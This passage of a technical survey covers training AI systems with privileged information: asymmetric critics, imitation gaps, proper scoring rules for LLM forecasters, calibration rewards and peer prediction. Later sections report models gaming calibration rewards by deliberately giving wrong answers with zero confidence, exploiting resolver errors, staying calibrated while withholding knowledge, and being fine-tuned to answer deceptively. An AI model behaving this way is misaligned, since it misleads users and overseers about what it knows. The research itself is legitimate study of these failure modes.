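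In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), the teacher instead pays a penalty for actions that the student can't reproduce. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, go further and remove the private information from the teacher's input. Two encoders learn to give matching representations of what the teacher and the student observe at the same moment, and the teacher acts only on that shared representation. Mammadov and colleagues compared the methods on tasks that included Corners, where the teacher sees which corner of a grid is the target and the student must search, and TunnelVision, where the student must turn to see obstacles that the teacher sees all around it. In CollectHealth, the student also has much more complex observations to interpret. The figures are the student's success rates:

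| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reward plus a bonus for agreeing with the teacher | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| *Student-Informed Teacher Training* | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward alone, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, all the copying methods matched or approached the teacher, which is good evidence that missing information caused the failures. On the first two tasks, a student with no teacher did as well as RAIL and better than every other method.

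RAIL succeeded by removing from its teacher's representation nearly all the information the student lacked. In Corners, a network trained to read the target from that representation was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four corners. When Mammadov and colleagues let the teacher's reward reshape the encoders, the private information returned, and the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%.

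### When copying is enough

According to Mammadov and colleagues, the imitation gap is zero if, once the student's observation is known, the rest of the teacher's observation makes no difference to the teacher's action. The teacher can therefore know much more than the student, as long as the extra information doesn't affect what it does.

The student can also close the gap by working out the hidden state. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, proved that copying can remain worse than the best available behaviour even with unlimited data. They also showed that this cannot happen when the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state, and the first observation determines the first state. A student can then track the state from its own history, and the data and computing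 time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If it misidentifies the state at some point in at most a fraction ε of episodes, each H steps long, it loses at most Hε of the teacher's reward.

Real robots rarely have such certainty. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure the doubt at each step as one minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over what the student might observe. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a student that has learned the right probabilities loses at most twice the sum of these doubts by copying the teacher. A student that is 99% sure of the state at a single decision can lose at most 0.02. In front of the two doors the doubt is 0.5, so the bound is 1, which is the most the student could lose anyway.

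Song and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots that saw only images. Copying was competitive with reinforcement learning when movements were nearly deterministic, but fell behind as they added random noise to the motors. They also found that the best teacher was sometimes one trained with more motor noise than the student would face. This may be because such a teacher acts similarly in similar states, so the student's small mistakes about the state matter less.

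### From confident actions to confident statements

These machines act without reporting anything, but the averaging result applies to any output that a student copies under log loss, including sentences. Suppose a doctor has read the biopsies of the ten patients with identical symptoms and writes "This is cancer" for seven and "This is not cancer" for three. A language model that learns to write these sentences from the symptoms alone gives each sentence the right probability. But as with one-word answers, the patient sees only one sentence, and it sounds as certain as the doctor was.

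If the model picks sentences at random according to their probabilities, it tells about three patients in ten that they don't have cancer, although its best guess is that they do. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, those answers are dishonest. If it always writes the likelier sentence, its answers are honest but leave out the 30% chance that they are wrong. It has no examples of "I can't tell without a biopsy", because the doctor never had reason to write that. Robert and Qader describe a related bias in language models taught by a copy of themselves that has read the solution.

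Using the same biopsies to score the model's stated probability, rather than to write the sentences it learns from, would reward an honest 0.7. In robotics, some critics similarly have access to the full state and score the student's actions without demonstrating any. Developers who need demonstrations could follow Nguyen and colleagues and restrict what the demonstrator uses. Their teacher slowed down in heavy rain, and the student could learn to do the same because its camera shows the rain. A doctor who wrote from the symptoms alone could likewise show the model when to express doubt, and developers could then use the biopsies to check whether the doctor's doubts were well calibrated.

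## Control policies trained with a critic that sees the full state

*Actor-critic* learning is a form of reinforcement learning that trains two models. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward the actor will receive from its current situation onward. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the estimate and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information the actor will never have.

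*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) gave the actor camera images and the critic the exact state of the simulator. A real robot using the policy, which was trained only in simulation, picked up, pushed and moved a block, and succeeded in all five attempts at each task. A policy trained to copy an expert with DAgger levelled off at a lower performance. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) lists many later successes that relied on an asymmetric critic, including a 2022 system that controlled the plasma in a fusion device.

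However, Pinto and colleagues' tasks hid very little from the actor. As Baisero and Amato (2022) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, each image showed virtually the whole workspace, unobstructed. The original method has difficulty when the actor has to seek out information.

### What a state-only critic misses

The rule for improving the actor is the *policy gradient*, which in simplified form is

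∇J = E[Σ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h)].

J is the actor's expected total reward. The history h is everything the actor has observed and done so far, and π(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a next. ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction of change in the actor's weights that makes action a more likely. Q(h, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a, and it determines how strongly training moves the weights in that direction.

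Nobody knows Q exactly. The final reward of a single attempt is a noisy estimate of it and arrives late, so many methods score each action immediately, using the critic's estimates V:

score = reward now + V(after the action) − V(before the action).

V can depend on the history, on the simulator's state s, or on both. The two-door example from the previous section shows why the choice matters. Looking first reduces the reward by 1 but guarantees the prize of 10, while guessing yields 0 on average, so training should make looking more likely. Suppose the actor looks only 1% of the time, always opens the correct door after looking, and otherwise picks a door at random. Its expected remaining reward is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 before it decides whether to look, and 10 after it has looked.

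Looking changes what the actor knows but doesn't move the prize, so a critic that sees only the state must give the same estimate before and after the look. Its best estimate is the average of 0.09 and 10, weighted by how often each situation occurs, which is about 0.19.

| Critic's input | V before looking | V after looking | Score for looking | Average score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
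| History | 0.09 | 10 | 8.91 | −0.09 |
| State | 0.19 | 0.19 | −1 | −0.19 |
| History and state | 0.09 | 10 | 8.91 | −0.09 |

The state-only critic gives looking a score of −1, which is just the penalty for looking. Guessing scores higher, so the actor learns to look even less.

Baisero and Amato proved that the problem is general. V(s) could safely replace V(h) if its average over the states possible given h equaled V(h). But two histories can support the same beliefs about the state and still lead the actor to behave differently. Their true values then differ, while the average of V(s) is the same for both, so that average is wrong for at least one of them. They also proved that V(s) generally has no fixed definition, because a state's value depends on what the actor knows when it gets there. In practice, the critic's target changes with the latest training data.

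The bias arises because the critic's estimate replaces later rewards. If training scores each action after the final reward arrives and subtracts only the estimate from before the action, looking scores 9 − 0.19 = 8.81 and guessing averages −0.19. The actor then learns to favor looking even with the state-only critic, because training subtracts the same number whatever the actor does.

### Adding the history back

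Baisero and Amato's correction is to give the critic both inputs. The history determines how the actor will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, the new estimate equals the old one:

V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h].

Replacing Q(h, a) with Q(h, s, a) therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

V(h) is already the right quantity for training the actor, so it is less obvious why giving the critic the state should help. Baisero and Amato argue that, in theory, a state drawn at random from those plausible given the history would work as well as the true one. They conjecture that the state helps because it summarizes a long history, which the critic would otherwise have to learn to interpret.

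The experiments compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require exploring and remembering, with 20 runs of each method. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can find out which is which only by visiting a priest. Only the critic with both inputs produced an agent that could solve these tasks. It also gave the best results on two shopping tasks, and on the remaining four it roughly matched the better of the other two critics. The state-only critic was competitive on just one task. It failed completely on four, settled slowly on mediocre behaviour on two, and on the last its performance collapsed partway through training.

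The critics' estimates at the fork fit this explanation. The state-only critic gave identical values whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The critic with both inputs gave a higher value after the visit, so the visit earned credit.

### Speed, and its limits

A critic can be unbiased and still learn slowly. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares upper bounds on the error that remains after a given amount of training. An actor can't store an ever-growing history, so it keeps a summary, such as its last few observations. *Aliasing* occurs when histories that support different beliefs lead to the same summary. Suppose the actor sees the prize on the left, but that observation later drops out of its summary. The probability of "left" is 1 given the full history, but only 0.5 given the summary. If the critic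 sees only the summary, the bound includes an extra error term that grows with the gap between the two beliefs. That term disappears if the critic also sees the state.

Another error term may grow, though, because the actor's update has to fit the critic's values, which now vary with facts the actor can't see. The analysis also assumes linear models and a fixed way of summarizing the history, so it gives a reason to expect faster learning in robots with neural networks but doesn't prove it.

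Cai and colleagues found a limit on the plain method, even with both inputs, for problems in which observations always carry some information about the state. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the number of training episodes the method needs can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Each round of training collects new episodes and does little computation on each, so a problem that requires an enormous amount of computation also requires an enormous number of episodes.

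The alternative method does more computation per episode. It uses the simulator's states to learn how probable each state is given the actor's recent observations. It then updates the actor for every possible short history at once, averaging the critic's values weighted by those probabilities. The method needs only polynomially many episodes, although its computing time still grows somewhat faster than a polynomial.

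### Choosing what to show the critic

Outside a simulator, developers rarely have the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proved that a critic that sees the history can also receive any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient. The signal can even be a fully informed expert's action. At the two doors, the critic could be given the door that the expert would open and use it to predict how the actor's choice will turn out. The actor would not have to imitate the expert, so no imitation gap would arise.

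Every such signal is safe in this sense, so developers need a way to pick a useful one. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. The first can be run before training. It removes the parts of the signal and the eventual reward that the history and action already predict, then checks whether the remainders are statistically related. The second trains one critic with the signal and another without it, then checks whether the signal reduces the squared error in predicting rewards.

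In an artificial problem, the state had five features. The actor saw the first two, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Adding those last two to the critic's input raised the total reward over training from about 106,000 to 123,000, and adding all three hidden features raised it to 119,000. The standard deviation between runs was 16,000 to 20,000, so the difference between 123,000 and 119,000 means little. But the signal with the two relevant features scored strongly on both tests. In a card-matching game, the critic with the full state had trouble converging, which Ebi and colleagues attribute to the many features that were probably irrelevant.

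### Critics that have the reference answer

The same method works for language models. The history is the prompt and the response so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes when the response is complete. Many developers now train without a critic. They sample several responses to each prompt and compare each one's reward with the group average, which gives every token in a response the same score. A critic can score the step where the reasoning went wrong differently from the steps before it.

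Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, gave a language-model critic hidden information z, such as the correct answer. They scored each token by R − V(h, z), where R is the final reward and V is the critic's prediction of it from the history h and z. Using z leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged if z doesn't depend on the next token, given h. A reference answer meets this condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards. The response's own reward doesn't, and a critic given R would predict it perfectly, so every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

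They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three sets of tasks. The critic saw the correct answer in a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and three other responses with their rewards in a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. In Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn, the critic saw the solved grid. The informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic or the group average in every setting. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the ordinary critic had done worse than the group average. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed. The experiments were small, with two or three runs per setting, and the rewards come from training rather than from separate test problems.

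In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) did use a separate test, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,460 problems, giving the critic the reference answers sped up learning, but accuracy on the competition problems peaked earlier and then fell. With about 40,000 training problems, the reference answers sped up training and also improved the competition results. On open-ended questions that another model graded against a *rubric* (a list of criteria), giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but didn't improve the trained model.

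Qi and colleagues note that the prompt determines the reference answer or rubric. An ideal critic could work out the answer to a mathematical problem, so supplying the answer only saves it effort. Baisero and Amato make a similar conjecture about the state. But even an ideal critic could not work out a biopsy result from a patient's cough, so supplying the result gives it new information.

In *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent receives a vague description of a program and has up to ten rounds of conversation to ask for details. A second model plays the human collaborator and answers from reference code that the agent can't see. Ten hidden tests then determine whether the agent's program succeeds. A clarifying question earns no reward by itself but makes success more likely. The critic sees both the conversation and the reference code, so it can learn to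 give credit to a question about a missing detail. Giving the critic this access, together with changes to how it learns, raised success rates by 6 percentage points over the best competing methods.

In this system, however, the critic's score for each turn becomes the agent's reward, so an inaccurate critic could teach the agent to ask the wrong questions. In Venkatraman and colleagues' main experiments, an inaccurate critic would only make training noisier, because the final reward still counts in full.

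### When an admission of ignorance wins

A critic with access to the biopsies only changes the scores of what the model writes, whereas the doctor who had read them gave the model sentences to copy.

Take the ten patients with identical symptoms again, seven of whom have cancer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and an admission of ignorance earns 0. The model currently writes "This is cancer" half the time and "I can't tell" the other half. It can therefore expect 0.5 for a patient with cancer and −1.5 for a patient without. A critic that sees the biopsy subtracts those amounts:

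| Model writes | Score if cancer (7 patients) | Score if no cancer (3 patients) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is cancer" | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| "I can't tell" | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The admission scores worse than the diagnosis for seven patients in ten. But the model can't distinguish those seven from the other three, so training adjusts its weights according to the average over all patients, and the admission becomes more likely. A critic without the biopsies would produce the same averages, −0.1 for the diagnosis and 0.1 for the admission.

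The reward determines which answer the model learns to give. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the same calculation would give 0.35 for "This is cancer" and −0.35 for "I can't tell", and the model would learn to bluff however much information the critic had. Comparing their method with self-distillation, Venkatraman and colleagues make the general point that giving hidden information to a teacher changes which behaviour is optimal, but giving it to a critic does not, because the reward still determines the optimum.

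Even a well-chosen reward can only reinforce sentences that the model sometimes writes. If the model never writes "I can't tell" during training, the critic can't score that admission, so developers may first have to train the model on examples of it.

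## Forecasters scored on events that had not happened yet

When a language model forecasts whether two countries will sign a treaty by March, the label is whether they sign. The model can't copy the label because the outcome isn't known yet, and no rater has to decide which answer sounds right. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets its best expected score by stating its own probability, as in the biopsy example.

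### Training on old news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for events by training a model on past events that occurred after its original training data ended. All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generates this kind of data, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Turtel and colleagues collected news articles published before a cutoff date and used only those articles to generate a yes-or-no question about an event due after it. The *predictor*, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, received the question and news from before the cutoff, reasoned in writing, and then gave a probability that the event would happen. A second language model, the *resolver*, read later news and determined whether it had happened. The resolver never saw the forecast, and training didn't change it. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions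 that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence.

The reward was the log score, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The predictor made four attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt's score with the group average. This is a form of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). A surprising outcome lowers the scores of most attempts, so comparing them with each other removes some of the effect of luck.

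The 5,120 training questions had cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. All test questions came later. The table gives results on the 293 test questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The *Brier score* is the average squared loss. The *calibration error* is the average gap, across ten bands of forecasts, between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. Lower is better for both.

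| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The untrained model was a poor starting point, with a Brier score barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 to everything. But the trained model also beat a much larger one, and averaging repeated forecasts improved the score far less than training did.

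### Five rules with the same ideal answer

The log score is one of many proper scoring rules. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used five of them to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two academic forecasting researchers, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, joined the team for this study. The team trained the model on 7,076 questions, tested it on 965 others, and changed only the reward between conditions.

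The Brier rule rewards a low squared loss. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the stated probability of the event. The other two rules come from a family that can give more weight to part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 0.5. The last column below gives the chance that a model ranks an event that happened above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

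| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. When Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log rule did slightly better even on the average Brier score, 0.1651 to 0.1662. Its advantage in calibration held up better, at 0.043 against 0.066.

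The same answer is best under all five rules, but the rules penalize errors differently. Suppose an event happens. Lowering the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 would have increased the penalty by 0.11 under the Brier rule and 0.22 under the log rule. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 would have increased the penalty by only 0.08 under the Brier rule, but by 1.61 under the log rule. The log rule therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. This difference can affect which errors training corrects when there are 200 training steps and eight attempts per question, though it wouldn't matter with unlimited training and a model that could learn every probability exactly.

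The researchers estimated that more than half of the improvement, under both the log and Brier rules, came from reducing a systematic bias in the model's probabilities. Only about 28% of the events happened, and after training the model gave low probabilities much more often. Better information about particular events contributed less. Its contribution was larger under the Brier rule than under the log rule, and that difference appeared again in the repeated runs.

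### How the update can reward overconfidence

A proper reward doesn't guarantee an honest incentive, because the training algorithm may change the reward before using it. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this division makes forecasters overconfident.

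Take an event that happens 70% of the time, and a group of three forecasts scored by the log rule:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if not | Average after subtracting the mean | Average after also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

Subtracting the mean leaves 0.7 as the best forecast, but dividing by the spread makes 0.8 the best. When the event happens, the three scores are close together, so dividing by their small spread magnifies the advantage of 0.8. When it doesn't happen, the scores are further apart, so the division magnifies the penalty less. The bias grows as the model moves towards higher forecasts.

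In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, the model ended up stating the highest available probability for every event more likely than 50% and the lowest for every event less likely. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect in cells, using the results of real experiments as labels. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

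Many developers also add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's reward as it moves away from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model states 0.9 four times as often as 0.7 for events that happen 70% of the time. If it can choose only between those two numbers, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1 against the log score, the best policy still states 0.9 about 46% of the time. The penalty can keep training stable, but it also preserves part of the original overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues left out both the division and the penalty for these reasons.

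### Confidence in the model's own answers

The same rewards can train a model to state how likely its own answer is to be correct, if a program holding the answer key can check it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

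c − (q − c)².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from two thirds of them. They compared it with a model rewarded only for correct answers, and tested both on similar questions from the HotpotQA dataset and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

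| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question used in training. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, but the remaining 0.21 is still large. The model had learned something general about its own reliability, though not enough for a user to take its percentages literally on a new subject.

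Unlike a forecaster, who can't change whether a treaty gets signed, a model in this task can exploit the scoring through its choice of answer. Under the Brier rule alone, the safest policy is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0. RLCR's extra point for correctness removes that incentive only if it is large enough relative to the calibration penalty. If developers double the penalty, a model that has probability p of being correct and states that confidence has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model should give one to every question that it would probably get wrong.

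Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With the doubled penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. With a log penalty, which makes giving up worthwhile when the probability of answering correctly is below about 0.65, accuracy on the hard questions fell to 2%. Some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is hardly a lie but withholds the model's best guess. RLCR's original reward did not cause this collapse.

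Even after RLCR, models' stated confidences cluster on a few values that correct and incorrect answers share, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state during training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* therefore proposes reading confidence from the network through a component that training can adjust directly, while *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

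### Leaked outcomes and mistaken resolvers

Hiding the future from a model is difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that search engines restricted to past dates still return pages with later additions. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the pandemic also prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because the ranking algorithm reflected later interest. The end dates developers give for their models' training data are also only approximate.

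Even the choice of questions can reveal an answer. If someone testing a model in 2025 includes only questions whose answers they already know, the answer to whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw.

During training, a leak rewards the model for being nearly certain when it has found the answer rather than forecast it. The model may then stay overconfident about real future events, where there are no leaks. *Future-as-Label* guards against several of these problems by generating questions only from earlier articles and using events from after the model's training data, but it still relies on publishers' dates.

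Resolver mistakes are a separate problem. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated system. If a resolver reverses 5% of outcomes at random, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a probability of 0.99 is 0.94. Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's mistakes add only noise, because it never sees the forecasts. Hiding the forecasts does stop the predictor from persuading the resolver, but the predictor could still learn any regular pattern in the resolver's mistakes. For example, if the resolver answers "no" whenever newspapers don't report that officials signed an obscure agreement, the best-scoring forecast is the probability that newspapers will report the signing. Predicting this is a mild form of evaluator simulation.

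Outcomes can't leak in live tournaments because nobody knows the answers yet. By late 2026, AI systems were competitive with the best human forecasters in these tournaments. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

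These contests test whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes. Such systems may search for evidence, use other software and revise their forecasts, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes. They may also copy public human forecasts.

Winning a contest also takes a different strategy from maximizing an expected score. If an election will affect most of the questions, a forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a good chance of coming first, but also of doing terribly. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. Developers who keep whichever model tops a ranking may select for the same overconfidence, even if each model was trained on a proper score.

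### Calibrated statements that say very little

Good calibration does not prove that a model reports its beliefs. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred becomes pope. Another forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the others about 0.5% each, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one favourite in five won rather than one in ten. But the second forecast is much more informative, and it gets a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

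The same trick would have worked on the 965 questions in the comparison of scoring rules. Events happened 27.0% of the time in the training data and 28.5% of the time in the test data. A model that answered 0.27 to every question would have had a calibration error of 0.015, lower than that of any trained model, but its Brier score would have been 0.204, worse than that of the model before training.

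A model could therefore be well calibrated while hiding everything it knows about the question. A good Brier score or ranking shows that its statements contain some of that knowledge, but not that they contain all of it. Developers can compare a model with its earlier version to see whether its reports have become more informative, but not whether it is still holding something back.

Another check is whether a model's probabilities for mutually exclusive answers add up to at most 1, as they should. Damani and colleagues sampled different answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each. After RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often above 1 on unfamiliar datasets. Confidences that total more than 1 can't all express one coherent set of beliefs, but these were still more consistent than those of a model trained only for correctness.

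### When the outcome never arrives

When no biopsy or later news report can settle a question, developers can score a report against what another informant says. The hidden information is that informant's *private signal*, which is what they observed or worked out for themselves.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start with a label z that is sometimes wrong. Let a be the probability that z is 0 when the truth is 1, and b the probability that z is 1 when the truth is 0. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the proper scores for a statement q under each true outcome, the corrected scores are

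R(q, 1) = [(1 − b)S(q, 1) − aS(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − a)S(q, 0) − bS(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

The correction works whenever a + b is not 1. The average of R over the label's errors then equals the score the true outcome would have given.

If a pathologist misses one cancer in ten at random, the best probability to state for the ten patients with identical symptoms falls from 0.7 to 0.63. With a = 0.1 and b = 0, the corrected scores average 0.7S(q, 1) + 0.3S(q, 0), so the best probability to state is 0.7 again.

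In practice, nobody knows the error rates without the truth. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often other informants agree. For each question, they turn three informants' stated probabilities into random yes-or-no signals. They then count how often one signal says yes, how often two both do, and how often all three do. If p is now the share of questions whose true answer is yes, the three frequencies are

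p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)b², and p(1 − a)³ + (1 − p)b³.

That gives three equations for the three unknowns p, a and b. But the pattern of agreement could look the same if everyone reversed their answers, so the developer also has to know whether the true answer is usually yes or usually no.

With enough questions and informants, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports contain some information about the truth. But the questions must be similar and independent, each informant must use the same strategy throughout, and the informants' errors must be unrelated once the truth is known. The last condition fails if the pathologist regularly overlooks the tumour that goes with these symptoms, and so finds only four of the seven cancers. Correcting for an average miss rate of one in ten would raise the best statement only from 0.40 to 0.44.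 On 14 datasets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues' method estimated forecasters' true accuracy better than earlier methods that also worked without outcomes.

*Peer prediction* is the broader family of methods that reward reports by comparing them with other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested one on language models. A small "expert" model estimates how probable another participant's answer is, first without and then with the answer that is being scored. The score is

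ln P(other answer | scored answer) − ln P(other answer).

The score is 0.47 if reading the scored answer raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 0.5 to 0.8, and −0.92 if it lowers the probability to 0.2. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to each other, and the other participants and the expert are honest, no participant can expect to gain by lying. Qiu and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result for participants with different priors, provided there are many participants and experts from the same population.

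In the training experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

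The method's results depended heavily on who the participants were. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive but favoured deception when two or three were. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though the results were mixed when three participants were deceptive. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where scores fell as accuracy rose.

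The theory does not cover participants who collude. Language models can make the same mistakes even without colluding, because they learn from much of the same text. If most of them repeat a popular misconception, repeating it may predict their answers better than the truth does. A model that could answer correctly could then score higher by giving the answer the others are likely to give.

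## Answering models trained on facts they did not know

A forecaster trained on outcomes states a probability and is scored on it. Language models more often learn to answer questions by copying answers that people or other models wrote, and those answers can contain facts the model doesn't know. As in forecasting, the labels are then true and the model can't see them when it answers, but it can learn to state guesses as if it knew them to be true.

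In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a language model questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Supervised fine-tuning on this example makes "Hubbard County" more probable after the question. The model can memorize the fact, but that won't help it locate any other town. The only behavior it can apply to other questions is naming a location when asked about an unfamiliar place. If the training data contains no answers like "I don't know," fine-tuning also makes such answers less likely.

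### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Researchers had long suspected that such examples cause *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been through only *pre-training*, the initial training on a large body of text. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

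| Category | Result of the test | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer is correct with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer is correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers are correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

Next, they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the data had almost no effect on this peak. After 50 passes, the model had memorized all the data, and the unknown facts had lowered its accuracy. With a dataset of only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8%. On questions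 about highly known facts, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

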